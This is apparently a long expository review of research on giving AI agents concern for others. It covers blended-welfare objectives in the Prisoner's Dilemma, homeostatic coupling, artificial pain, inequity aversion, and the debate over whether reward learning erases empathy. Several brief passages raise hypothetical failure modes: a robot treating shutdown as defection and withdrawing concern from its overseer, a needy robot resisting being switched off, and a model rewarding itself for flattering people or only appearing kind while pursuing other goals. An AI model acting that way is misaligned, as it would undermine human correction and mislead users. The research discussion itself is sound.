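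In some layouts the assistant did harm by leaving things as they were. One bystander started in a corner behind a box. Moving the box would not have helped the user, who never had a goal in that corner, so the assistant left the bystander there. A robot that considers only its owner's options would leave the cat in the cupboard for the same reason, unless the owner wanted something from the cupboard.

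Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the user-only version had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers weighted the two people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should put first.

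## Giving another's welfare weight in the agent's own objective

Albarracin and colleagues built agents with a predictor of the partner and a separate weight, λ, on the partner's outcomes. The researchers could therefore improve the predictor while leaving λ at 0, or raise λ without changing the predictor.

### The blended objective

For each action it could take, the agent calculates

G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

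and favours the action with the lowest total. G stands for expected free energy, a score from active inference. This theory from neuroscience describes an agent as acting to make its own model of the world come true, including the outcomes that the model marks as preferred. A plan gets a low score if it will probably lead to preferred outcomes or teach the agent something. As Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues explain in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), one can translate this into the terms of reinforcement learning by treating the logarithm of an outcome's probability under the agent's model as its reward. Then −G is a lower bound on expected reward plus expected information gain.

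In the experiments of Albarracin and colleagues, G is much simpler. G_self is the agent's own expected payoff with a minus sign in front, and G_other is the partner's. The agent therefore tries to maximise

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

Versions that learn about their partner also get a bonus for actions likely to reveal the partner's λ. The agents are planners rather than RL agents, because they calculate their choices from known payoffs instead of learning by trial and error. But a designer could put the same weighted sum into an RL agent's reward function, and the researchers expect any design that separates prediction from concern to behave similarly.

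### How much concern cooperation takes

The agents played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, over repeated rounds. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays the agent more, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

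Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns the agent 3p on average and defecting earns it 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, so cooperating costs it 1 + p. The partner receives 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p, if the agent cooperates, and 1 − p if it defects. Cooperating therefore gives the partner 4 − p more. In a single round, the agent should cooperate when

λ(4 − p) > (1 − λ)(1 + p)

which simplifies to

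λ > (1 + p)/5

The threshold is 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate. It is higher for a cooperative partner because cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, whereas cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a partner it expected to defect and defect against one it expected to cooperate.

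Albarracin and colleagues use the same expression, (p + 1)/5, in their model of the partner. For two identical agents, however, they derive a threshold of 0.420, just outside this range, because they assume the partner cooperates with probability 0.881 if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if it defects. With one probability for both cases, their formula reduces to (p + 1)/5. A single probability seems more appropriate for one round, because the partner cannot react to a move it has not seen.

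The agents also choose with some randomness, using the exponential rule from inverse planning with β = 4, so cooperation rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping from never to always. At λ = 0.5, two agents that each expect the other to cooperate 91% of the time will each cooperate about 91% of the time. They should then both cooperate in the same round about 83% of the time, which is what the simulation found.

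### Prediction without concern

The main comparison used three kinds of agent, with 25 runs of 100 rounds for each pairing. The first was selfish (λ = 0) and used a fixed method to predict its partner. The second was also selfish (λ = 0) but learned about its partner by keeping many candidate descriptions of the partner's behavior and giving more weight to those that fitted the partner's moves. The third learned in the same way but had λ = 0.6.

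Two selfish agents of the same type never both cooperated, while two caring agents both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Better prediction did not produce cooperation at λ = 0 because cooperating lowers a selfish agent's payoff in the current round by 1 + p. That loss is greater than zero for every p, so a better estimate of p cannot change the agent's choice. The experiment therefore illustrates the distinction between prediction and concern more than it tests it.

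Prediction mattered more near the threshold. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which both players cooperated when they had the same λ.

| λ of both agents | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.4 | 28.5 | 53.0 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| 0.7 | 99.7 | 99.1 |

The researchers call the benefit of learning modest. That fits another experiment, in which the partner had λ = 0.7 and learning raised mutual cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points. But when both agents had λ = 0.4, learning nearly doubled mutual cooperation. So understanding a partner can make a large difference when an agent already gives the partner's welfare almost enough weight to cooperate.

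The paper's results are also inconsistent about where the threshold lies. With a partner at λ = 0.7 and no learning, an agent at λ = 0.2 reached mutual cooperation in 1.8% of rounds in one experiment and 49% in another that the paper describes in the same terms. The 49% would make sense if that agent expected its partner to defect, since this lowers the threshold to 0.2.

All these agents considered only the current round. Looking further ahead can produce cooperation with little or no concern for the partner, if the partner reciprocates. The standard example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. An agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated with it in 47% of rounds when planning one round ahead and in 95% when planning two. Even a selfish agent that plans two rounds ahead should cooperate, because it gets 3 + 5 = 8 if it cooperates now and defects next round, but 5 + 1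 = 6 if it defects in both. It makes a new plan each round, so it keeps postponing the defection.

Cooperation with someone who can retaliate is therefore weak evidence of concern. A robot that cooperates only to avoid retaliation has no such reason to free a cat from a cupboard, because the cat can't retaliate. Defection is just as hard to interpret, because an observer of this game could not tell malice from indifference. When Albarracin and colleagues gave the partner's payoff a negative weight, so that the agents valued each other's losses, pairs defected in 100% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for selfish pairs.

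### When the other side does not care

Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 meets a partner that defects every round. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the partner gets 5, so its objective is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If it defects, both get 1, so its objective is 1. The agent therefore cooperates every time, and after 100 rounds it has 0 points while the partner has 500. Recognising the partner as a defector does not help, because the 2.5 was already calculated for a partner that defects.

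The simulations gave the same result. An agent with λ = 0.6 predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly but still earned 0.00 per round, while the defector earned 5.00. When two agents had unequal weights, the one that gave the other's welfare less weight earned more, and the gap grew with the difference in λ.

The agent is following its objective, because a total of 5 points is more than the 2 that mutual defection would bring. Whether this is a fault depends on who bears the loss. A robot that gives up some battery charge may leave nobody worse off, but an agent that is generous when negotiating for a client costs the client money.

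Albarracin and colleagues suggest conditional concern as a remedy, with λ rising or falling according to how much the partner seems to care, but they have not yet tested it in this framework. Based on the thresholds, λ would need to stay above roughly 0.4 with a reliable cooperator and fall below roughly 0.2 with a constant defector. At values in between, the agent would still give to the defector.

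Withdrawing concern from a partner who defects has drawbacks. Pairs with a fixed λ of 0.7 quickly returned to cooperation after one of them defected by chance. If both withdrew their concern after a defection, one accident could leave them defecting against each other permanently. Conditional concern is also poorly suited to those who cannot repay it, such as a cat. And a robot that counted being switched off as a defection might stop giving weight to the welfare of the person who switched it off, even if that person had good reason to do so.

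Another remedy would change the setting instead of λ. If other potential partners could see how each player had behaved, a player who defected would lose future cooperation. The researchers expect this to lower the λ needed for cooperation, but they have not tested that either.

### Agents with needs of their own

In these games, the designers choose λ and the agents have no needs. Homeostatic agents start from needs instead. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and energy within a range it can survive. A homeostatic RL agent receives its reward for bringing such a variable closer to its ideal level, called the set point:

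r = k(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

The drive D measures how far the agent's internal state is from the set point, and k is a scaling constant. Suppose the set point for energy is 0, D is the square of the energy level and k = 100. If the agent's energy is −0.5, a meal that adds 0.1 lowers D from 0.25 to 0.16 and gives a reward of 9. If its energy is already 0, the same meal raises D to 0.01 and gives a reward of −1. The reward for eating therefore depends on how hungry the agent is.

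Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked when such an agent would feed another. They compared an agent that could observe its partner's energy with one whose own drive included the partner's:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Raising a partner's energy from −0.5 to −0.4 now earns the agent a reward of 4.5, half of what it would get for feeding itself in the same state. The agent's own need has a weight of 1 and the partner's has a weight of 0.5, so the partner's share of the objective, λ, is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The agent loses at least as much reward by letting the partner go hungry as it gains by feeding it later, so it can't increase its total reward by creating a need and then relieving it.

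The researchers also trained agents with neither observation nor coupling, and agents with both. The simplest task was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent had access to food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. At each step, each agent's energy had a 0.1 probability of dropping from high to low. An episode ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

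Over 20 training runs of each type, only the coupled agents learned to keep both themselves and their partners fed. Without coupling, agents that could see their partner did about as badly as those that could not. Their objective would lead one to expect this, because passing food always put them at risk of low energy and brought them nothing. The coupled agents had a reason to use what they observed. Those that could see the partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that could not see it passed food constantly, to be safe.

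In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a five-square corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In a third, both agents moved around an open field, and each had a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that dropped its energy to −0.7 and left it unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner, but uncoupled agents did not, even though either of them might be the next to need help.

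### Reading another's need from its expression

In those comparisons, the program gave each agent its partner's true energy level. A more realistic agent would have to infer it. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Each agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same decoder on its partner's expression. The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

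| Agent with the food | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Is coupled to it | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Observes it and is coupled to it | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and loses 0.003 per step would starve after about 333 steps without food, so the agents that only observed seem not to have fed it. Coupling made the pair last six to eight times as long.

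Coupled agents that used an untrained decoder still kept their partners alive for well over a thousand steps on average, even though the decoder's readings should be meaningless. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and suspect it is related to energy being continuous in this task. Until someone explains it, the corridor results are only moderate evidence that the agents helped because they read their partners correctly.

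The decoder also works only because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. It is another way of understanding others by consulting oneself, and an agent using it would misread a cat, whose purring can mean contentment or pain.

The experiments also don't let agents relieve shared distress by turning away from the partner instead of helping. A useful follow-up would add a door and test whether the agents leave or help.

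### Artificial pain and mirror neurons

Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling into the agent's drive, whereas a group led by Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to get a network to learn the connection between its own pain and another's. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) argue that software trained to recognise sad faces treats emotion as a label. They think an empathic agent needs an internal state that works like an emotion, a way to activate that state when it perceives another's emotion, and a way to tell whose emotion it is.

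Their agent's internal state is artificial pain, which they base on how badly the state of its body fits its expectations. In simplified form, the mismatch is

½(sensed − predicted sensation)² + ½(estimated state − expected state)²

If a robot's arm is bent, the readings from its camera and joint sensors no longer match the predictions of its body model, and the total rises. But this measure treats injury as a kind of surprise, so it works only while the robot's expectations stay fixed. If the robot learned to expect a bent arm, its measured pain would fade even though the arm was still damaged.

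The agent learns to respond to another's pain through its own experience. When it is in pain, it produces an outward sign, such as a cry, and perceives that sign as it does so. The network strengthens connections between units that are active together, so the units for making the sign become linked to those for perceiving it. Later, when another agent makes the same sign, perceiving it activates the observer's own units for making it, and these activate its pain state. Other units respond only when the agent itself acts, which allows the network to distinguish its own pain from another's.

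Feng and colleagues used the model to have agents rescue companions in a grid world. They present it as a model of mirror neurons. Researchers now doubt the role of these cells in human empathy, but the model's learning rule does not depend on that role. The rule resembles Heyes's account of how experience forms mirror neurons, and it has the weakness her account implies. If the robot often heard cries when nothing was hurting it, further learning could weaken the link between the sound and its own pain.

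Here too, a designer has to make relief depend on rescuing the companion, not on moving out of earshot. Tong and colleagues, from the same group, added a term for the other's position to the agent's reward in their later vat experiments instead of using pain.

### Must a caring robot be vulnerable?

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man, make a stronger claim for needs in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). As Albarracin and colleagues summarise it, stable care depends on an agent having homeostatic stakes of its own. A robot that could be harmed would have some basis for understanding harm. Yoshida and Man add that as a truly vulnerable agent's condition worsens, it becomes less able to look after itself, so its condition worsens further.

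Vulnerability could fill a gap in Empathic DQN, which gives a robot that has never been in danger no reason to protect the cat.

The experiments so far offer limited support for the idea that care depends on vulnerability. Vulnerability alone is not enough, because Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could starve and still let their partners starve. It is also not necessary for helpful behaviour, at least in simple settings, since Albarracin and colleagues' agents cooperate without having any needs. Vulnerability might still make care more stable or more general. To test this, researchers could give an invulnerable agent the same reward for its partner's welfare and see whether it behaves differently from a vulnerable one in new situations or after further training. None of Yoshida and Man's conditions included such an agent.

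A robot with needs also has something to protect from people. In the drive formula, the agent's hunger counts twice as much as its partner's, so if both are equally hungry and there is one meal, the agent eats it. A designer who wants a robot to accept being switched off might not want it to have a strong need for power.

### Rewarding fairness

Another way to make an agent respond to others' outcomes is to have it compare those outcomes with its own. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike unequal results:

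subjective reward = own reward − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which others are behind)

The weights a and b are crude models of envy and guilt, respectively. Because agents in a long game earn rewards at different times, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 5b, while cooperating gets it 3. It therefore prefers to cooperate if b is above 0.4, which is also the threshold for λ when the partner is certain to cooperate. It always defects against a defector, because cooperating brings 0 − 5a and defecting brings 1. A preference for fairness therefore produces the behavior that conditional concern is meant to produce in this game.

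Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five RL agents in two games where selfishness earns more reward at first but leaves everyone worse off later. In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point of reward each, but the apples stop growing if waste fills a river some distance away. Cleaning the river earns no reward directly, so each agent does best if another agent cleans it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents have taken all its apples. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 away from another agent.

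Ordinary RL agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it helped much more than guilt in Harvest. A single envious agent was enough to protect the apples there because it fined those who took too many.

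Timing seems to explain much of the effect. An RL agent struggles to connect an apple it takes now with a bare patch hundreds of steps later, but an inequity penalty arrives almost as soon as the agent earns more or less than the others. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Envy achieved its result through fines that used up a large part of what the group gained. Guilt avoided this waste but worked only when nearly every agent had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, so the protection expected from the one-round calculation did not carry over to the longer games.

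A smaller experiment shows that aversion to inequality also differs from concern for others. Two agents had apples in separate rooms, and one had twice as many as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Pressing it gained the poorer agent no apples, but envious agents did it anyway. If they had 10 and 20 apples, with a = 5, the poorer agent's subjective reward would be 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. Destroying the other's 20 apples would raise it to 10.

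Adding a guilt term to the agents' objective led them to make kinder choices. They pressed a button that gave the other player extra apples, and also one that gave away their own. But the term applies only while an agent is ahead. If a robot and a cat both have nothing, the term gives the robot no reason to help the cat.

### An objective for kindness

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes to train language models on other people's welfare directly. He defines kindness as a motive to maximise the reward functions of everyone the model knows, over all future time:

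maximise Σ over people j of E[R_j(now) + γR_j(next step) + γ²R_j(the step after) + …]

Here R_j is person j's reward function, and E is the expected value given what the model knows. Hewson would make kindness itself the model's goal. He worries that current methods reward a model for appearing kind, which might teach it to behave well while pursuing some other goal.

The training procedure applies the idea of trading places to conversation. The model writes a reply, then swaps the names attached to the messages so that it reads the conversation from the other person's side. It predicts what that person will say next, estimates how rewarding the exchange was for them, and uses that estimate as the reward for its own reply. A separate part of the network makes the predictions and trains only on prediction errors, which in theory prevents the model from predicting whatever would earn it the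 most reward.

To estimate another person's reward, Hewson assumes that it resembles the model's own. This is the golden rule again, and it is a large assumption to make when the model is a language model and the other person is human. He intends to replace it with inverse reinforcement learning, which would bring back the problem of separating people's wishes from their mistakes. For now, he also counts only what happens within the conversation, so a reply that pleased someone today but led them to lose their savings next month would look kind.

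Hewson acknowledges that nobody has tested the method and that it has no proof of safety. It also needs a new network design, and a model that puts kindness first would follow instructions less closely and so need new safeguards.

Another weakness of the training loop is that the reward depends on a reply the model predicts, not on what the person says or how they fare afterwards. A model that expected people to enjoy flattery could reward itself for flattering them. An early test could compare the model's estimates with ratings from the people it had talked to, collected after they had seen how its advice turned out.

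## Whether empathy arises by default and whether training removes it

Yoshida and Man's agents fed their partners only when the designers built the partner's hunger into the agent's own drive. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that some concern for others can appear without that step, as a side effect of how an agent learns to predict reward. If so, a robot that has learned to avoid damage to itself might also dislike damage to a cat, even though its reward function has no term for the cat. Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that further learning would soon remove the dislike.

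### How concern could spill over

Millidge's argument starts from an agent with two learned parts. A world model learns to predict what the agent will perceive by compressing each situation into a long list of numbers called a latent state. A reward model then predicts reward from this list. The agent needs a reward model because it cannot try everything. For example, a robot planning a route near the stairs has to estimate how bad a fall would be without falling.

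An efficient world model reuses concepts. "I am damaged" and "the cat is damaged" both involve damage, and representing them entirely separately would take about twice the storage and data. The latent states for the two situations therefore end up close together. The reward model was trained only on the robot's own damage, but if it makes similar predictions for similar states, it also predicts part of the penalty when the cat is damaged.

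A very small model shows the effect. Suppose the latent state has three entries, "robot", "cat" and "damaged", each either 0 or 1. The reward model gives each entry a weight and adds up the weights of the entries that are 1. The robot has received a reward of 0 when undamaged and −10 when damaged, so the weights must be 0 for "robot" and −10 for "damaged". The weight for "cat" is still at its initial 0. The model also predicts −10 for a damaged cat, because the robot has had no experience that distinguishes damage in general from damage to itself.

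This prediction is a mistake by the standard of the reward function, and Millidge calls it misgeneralisation. It is separate from theory of mind, which he expects any sufficiently powerful world model to acquire because modelling other minds improves prediction. His example of understanding without concern is AIXI, a theoretical agent that knows the exact value of every situation it can imagine. AIXI could simulate a person's distress perfectly and feel nothing, because it has no learned reward model that could misgeneralise.

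### What the account predicts

If Millidge is right, an agent's concern for other beings should increase gradually with their resemblance to it, because the latent states of similar beings lie closer to its own. Concern should also occur in nearly all mammals and birds, whose brains he thinks share this design. He suggests that larger networks might have wider concern because they form better general concepts, but adds that they might also make finer distinctions, which would narrow it. Either result would fit this prediction, so it does not help to test the theory.

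The evidence he cites fits the other predictions. People empathise more with members of their own group, and their empathy for a species closely tracks how recently it shared an ancestor with us. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive painful shocks. They also avoid pulling a lever that gives them food if it shocks another rat. Elephants and dolphins look after injured companions, and apes comfort the losers of fights.

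Other explanations fit these findings too. Natural selection would also favour more concern for relatives than for strangers. A rat might leave the lever alone because another rat's squeal signals danger or is unpleasant in itself. The animal studies are good evidence that something like empathy is widespread, but weak evidence that it is a by-product of reward learning.

In a brain-imaging study of adolescents who grew up amid the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Jewish Israelis and Palestinian Arabs both responded at first to people from either side. Their response to the other side then fell, while their response to their own side rose. Millidge argues that people must learn to suppress empathy in this way, since evolution could not have specified in advance who would be on which side. The study's result supports the idea that an automatic response comes first, but does not show where that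 response comes from.

Millidge's account of psychopathy makes a more distinctive prediction: if empathy depends on the reward model, people who have little of it should also have wider problems learning from reward. People with psychopathy do often take extreme risks and learn poorly from punishment, and many have an underactive amygdala, a brain region that helps link situations with bodily reactions. But his account has as much trouble as the perception-action account explaining the patients who had never felt pain but still responded to other people's, because they had no pain of their own that could spill over.

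### Why further learning should remove it

Byrnes's objection is that each instance of spillover produces a prediction error, and learning corrects prediction errors. In an example he has used, eating a cookie gives an agent a reward of 10, and the agent has learned to value being about to eat one at 10. Because the situations are similar, it also values "Joe is about to eat a cookie" at 2. Then Joe eats his cookie and the agent receives nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later reward to expect, temporal-difference learning gives

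V ← 2 + 0.1 × (0 − 2) = 1.8

Each further cookie removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value after n cookies is 2 × 0.9ⁿ. It is about 0.70 after ten cookies, 0.24 after twenty and 0.03 after forty. A negative value, such as a dislike of seeing Joe in pain, shrinks toward zero in the same way.

The value can reach zero only if the agent's network can distinguish the two situations, which the three-entry model cannot fully do. Suppose the robot meets four cases equally often: itself damaged, itself undamaged, the cat damaged and the cat undamaged. Only the first brings a penalty of −10, and no set of three weights fits all four. The weights with the smallest average squared error predict −2.5 for a damaged cat and +2.5 for an undamaged one, so the robot would keep preferring an undamaged cat by 5 points, however many cats it saw. If the latent state gains a fourth entry, which is 1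 only when the robot itself is damaged, the reward model can fit all four cases exactly and the preference disappears.

Byrnes expects any competent agent to have something like the fourth entry, because its world model must distinguish itself from others to make good predictions. If he eats tofu, he tastes it and feels full. If his friend Ahmed eats it, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry. He compares this to telling tofu from feta, which look alike and are both food. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta until the first bite, but no adult's opinion of feta depends on their opinion of tofu. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one.

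He accepts that another kind of overlap lasts. The concept of tofu is active whether he or Ahmed is eating tofu, because it remains useful for prediction in both cases. A network can therefore represent itself and others in much the same way and still value only its own outcomes, so overlapping activity is poor evidence that it cares about others.

The argument has a gap, because an agent corrects its values only for situations it encounters. An agent that is attracted to Joe's cookies will soon discover its mistake. But a robot that expects a penalty for hurting the cat will avoid hurting it, and so may never learn there is none. Mistaken aversions should therefore last longer than mistaken attractions, which helps if the aim is to prevent harm. The aversions would still fade if the robot sometimes acted at random to explore, or often saw cats injure themselves.

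### Could the spillover survive?

Adults do wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, so something must preserve at least part of the response. Marc Carauleanu, who studies the overlap between representations of self and other in AI systems, has suggested that attitudes to risk might preserve it. Monkeys tend to seek risk when gambling for small amounts of juice and avoid it for larger amounts. If people also like small gambles, that appeal might outweigh the small prediction error from Joe's cookie, and the brain might not correct the value. Carauleanu's hypothesis was tentative and didn't include a model of how the brain would implement it.

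Byrnes finds this insufficient because there is no real gamble. He imagines someone who loves chocolate chip cookies but does not care for peanut butter ones that look the same. If a label and a trusted friend both identify a plate as peanut butter, she takes a brownie from the next plate rather than eat a cookie on the remote chance that both are wrong. She can be even more certain that a cookie in Joe's hand will not end up in her mouth. A taste for risk might change how much she values a cookie, but she gets nothing from Joe's, so its value to her still tends to zero. Carauleanu agreed that the brain probably has special mechanisms that prevent the unlearning.

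Millidge also accepted much of the objection in the discussion of his essay. He agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and noted that people become less sensitive to suffering they see often. He now presents the spillover as something other processes could build on. Another brain region could check whether the person in pain is a friend or an enemy, then issue a real penalty or reward. Similarly, an AI designer might strengthen the early spillover through further training. This position is easier to defend, but accepting it means giving up the hope that reward learning alone would keep an agent caring.

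A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that ordinary life might also supply the missing reward, because in very social species others' well-being often predicts one's own. A child eats better when its parents are well, and being nice to people brings benefits in almost any community. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits once circumstances change. He avoided driving as a child because it was illegal, but this left him with no lasting feeling that driving was bad. He added that adolescents are notorious for caring little about their parents' welfare even while they still depend on them.

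The commenter's argument could explain why people stay kind to those around them, since kindness usually continues to benefit the person who shows it. But such kindness, like a selfish agent's cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, need not extend to those who cannot return it.

### A real reward for another's feelings

If learning erases values that reward does not support, lasting sympathy needs a reward of its own. Suppose spillover leads the agent to value Joe's enjoyment at 2 initially, and the enjoyment also gives the agent a real reward of 2. The prediction error is then 2 − 2 = 0, so the value stays at 2 however many cookies Joe eats. If the reward were 0.5, the value would settle at 0.5, regardless of the starting value.

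*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that people evolved such a reward. It divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose innate circuits issue rewards and penalties. Genes cannot simply specify "feel good when a friend is happy", because the cortex learns its concepts from scratch and none of them comes with a label that an innate circuit could look up. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem.

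Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, explains his solution using the example of a spider. An innate circuit can detect a visible spider from its shape and movement and issue a penalty. It cannot directly detect a spider hiding behind the sofa, although that is dangerous too. Suppose seeing a spider brings a penalty of −10, and the thought of a hidden one starts with a value of −8 because it resembles seeing one. If only the sight brings a penalty, thinking about hidden spiders ten times with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks that value to about −2.8, and people could then deal with a spider by closing their eyes.

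Byrnes's proposed solution is to generalise before the reward is issued. A predictor learns which patterns in the cortex accompany the innate reaction to a visible spider, and can then trigger that reaction itself when a similar pattern occurs. The thought of the hidden spider then brings a real penalty of, say, −8, so there is no prediction error and the fear persists. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal, whereas the spillover that Millidge describes is downstream, because the agent expects a reward that never arrives.

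The predictor also learns, but Byrnes argues that it doesn't unlearn the hidden spider because the brain controls when the predictor learns. The brain updates it while the person is attending to what is in front of them. While they are imagining or remembering something, the predictor still produces an output, but its learning rate is at or near zero.

He thinks the brain uses the same method to respond to other people's feelings:

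1. Innate detectors respond to a human face, voice or way of walking, and switch on a signal that marks the current thought as being about another person.
2. This signal briefly draws attention away from the observer's own body. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings then settle into a state that fits the rest of the thought, which is about the other person.
3. A predictor that has learned from the observer's own body what pleasure and displeasure look like in the cortex reads this state. It does not update at that moment, so it cannot learn that another's pain doesn't hurt the observer.
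4. Because the signal from step 1 is on, the innate circuits treat the reading as the other person's feeling and issue a reward or penalty.

The size and sign of the reward depend on two more quantities. In simplified form,

reward = attitude × importance × perceived feeling

The observer's attitude is positive towards a friend and negative towards an enemy. Importance is how much the encounter arouses the observer, so a boss's mood has more effect than a neighbour's. If a friend's displeasure is −3, the attitude is 1 and the importance is 2, the observer's reward is −3 × 1 × 2 = −6, and the observer wants to help. If the other person is an enemy and the attitude is −1, the reward is +6, and the observer enjoys the enemy's misfortune.

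This process takes a fraction of a second and does not require the observer to imagine the other's situation in any detail. It also separates how the observer feels about someone from how that person feels. In Byrnes's example, one predictor learns that the arrival of Zoe, a tyrannical boss, is stressful for him, while another tracks whether Zoe seems stressed. He believes the same circuit produces the wish to be liked, because it responds most strongly when someone is looking at the observer and therefore thinking about the observer.

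The proposal explains why sympathy can last, but the reward depends on how the other person seems to be doing, so an observer can avoid the penalty by looking away.

### How much neuroscience supports the proposal

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors. Almost all animals have innate behaviors toward their own species, such as mating and fighting, so their brains must have some way of detecting other members of it. He places the visual detectors mainly in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that processes simple visual patterns, and many of the predictors in the amygdala. He is fairly confident about the control of attention and learning, but calls the circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative.

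He marks many details as guesses. The signal for "thinking of another person" might be in a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, but he has no particular evidence for that location. He suggests acetylcholine or serotonin might help turn attention away from the observer's body, but has no strong opinion about which. The step that protects sympathy from being unlearned therefore depends on one of the less established parts of the proposal.

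Studies of rats provide some behavioural support. Rats choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helps another rat (Márquez et al., 2015), and they free trapped rats, but only ones they are friendly with (Bartal et al., 2014). That selectiveness fits a circuit whose output depends on the rat's attitude toward the other animal. But Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Rats might make a certain squeak when they are happy, and hearing it might be rewarding in itself. He also found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, which the negative half of the circuit would predict.

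Psychological experiments may not settle the matter either. When a commenter on *Social drives 1* suggested several, such as recording people's facial muscles while they think about a rival, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain almost any result. The theory therefore does not yet make firm predictions about behaviour. A more useful test would trace the nerve fibres that leave the brainstem's face detector to see whether they reach cells that respond whenever an animal detects another of its kind. The latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still describes the account as a sketch.

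Byrnes's objection to empathy by default does not depend on this proposal. Even if the brain protects sympathy in some other way, an RL agent would still need either a reward for others' welfare or a way to stop the correction.

Yoshida and Man's decoder works much like Byrnes's predictor, because each agent trained it on itself and then used it on its partner. They also found that observing a partner's need was not enough to make an agent help, which agrees with Byrnes. This is a weak test of Millidge's idea, because the agents seem to have received their own and their partner's energy levels as separate numbers, which would leave little overlap through which the value of one could carry over to the other.

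### Systems that stop learning

The unlearning argument assumes that the agent keeps learning. Byrnes contrasts humans, who learn desires continuously, with "train-then-deploy" systems, which stop learning after a training phase. He notes that brains sometimes work this way too, as when a young bird imprints on a parent. Most language models also run with fixed weights after release.

In the cookie example, an agent that stopped learning after ten of Joe's cookies would keep valuing them at 0.70. How much spillover remains therefore depends on how much correction takes place before training ends. An agent that had trained for millions of steps among others, without any reward for their welfare, would probably have almost none left. One that had trained alone might keep all of it, but it would know very little about others and might not recognise that a cat was in trouble.

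Designers could try to stop training while the agent still has some concern for others. This would be difficult because an agent becomes competent around others largely through the same experience that corrects its spillover. Even if they succeeded, later training on a new task that gave no weight to others would resume the correction from where it had stopped.

Keeping the source of the reward fixed looks more promising than keeping the agent's values fixed. In a common method for training language models, developers first train a separate network to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its predictions as the reward. If they keep this network fixed, its generalisations feed into the reward, like those of Byrnes's predictor. If it gave a higher reward for answers that considered a bystander, further training would reinforce that consideration instead of erasing it. But this would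 not be empathy by default in Millidge's sense, because any concern would come from the people whose ratings trained the network, not from the model's own pleasures and pains.

### What researchers have found in trained networks

Millidge predicts that networks trained among other agents should develop units like mirror neurons, because a concept such as "grasping" is useful whether the network or another agent is doing it. Engineers have built models inspired by mirror neurons, but *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) notes that how mirroring contributes to understanding and imitation remains underexplored. There is even less evidence about whether mirroring leads a network to care about other agents.

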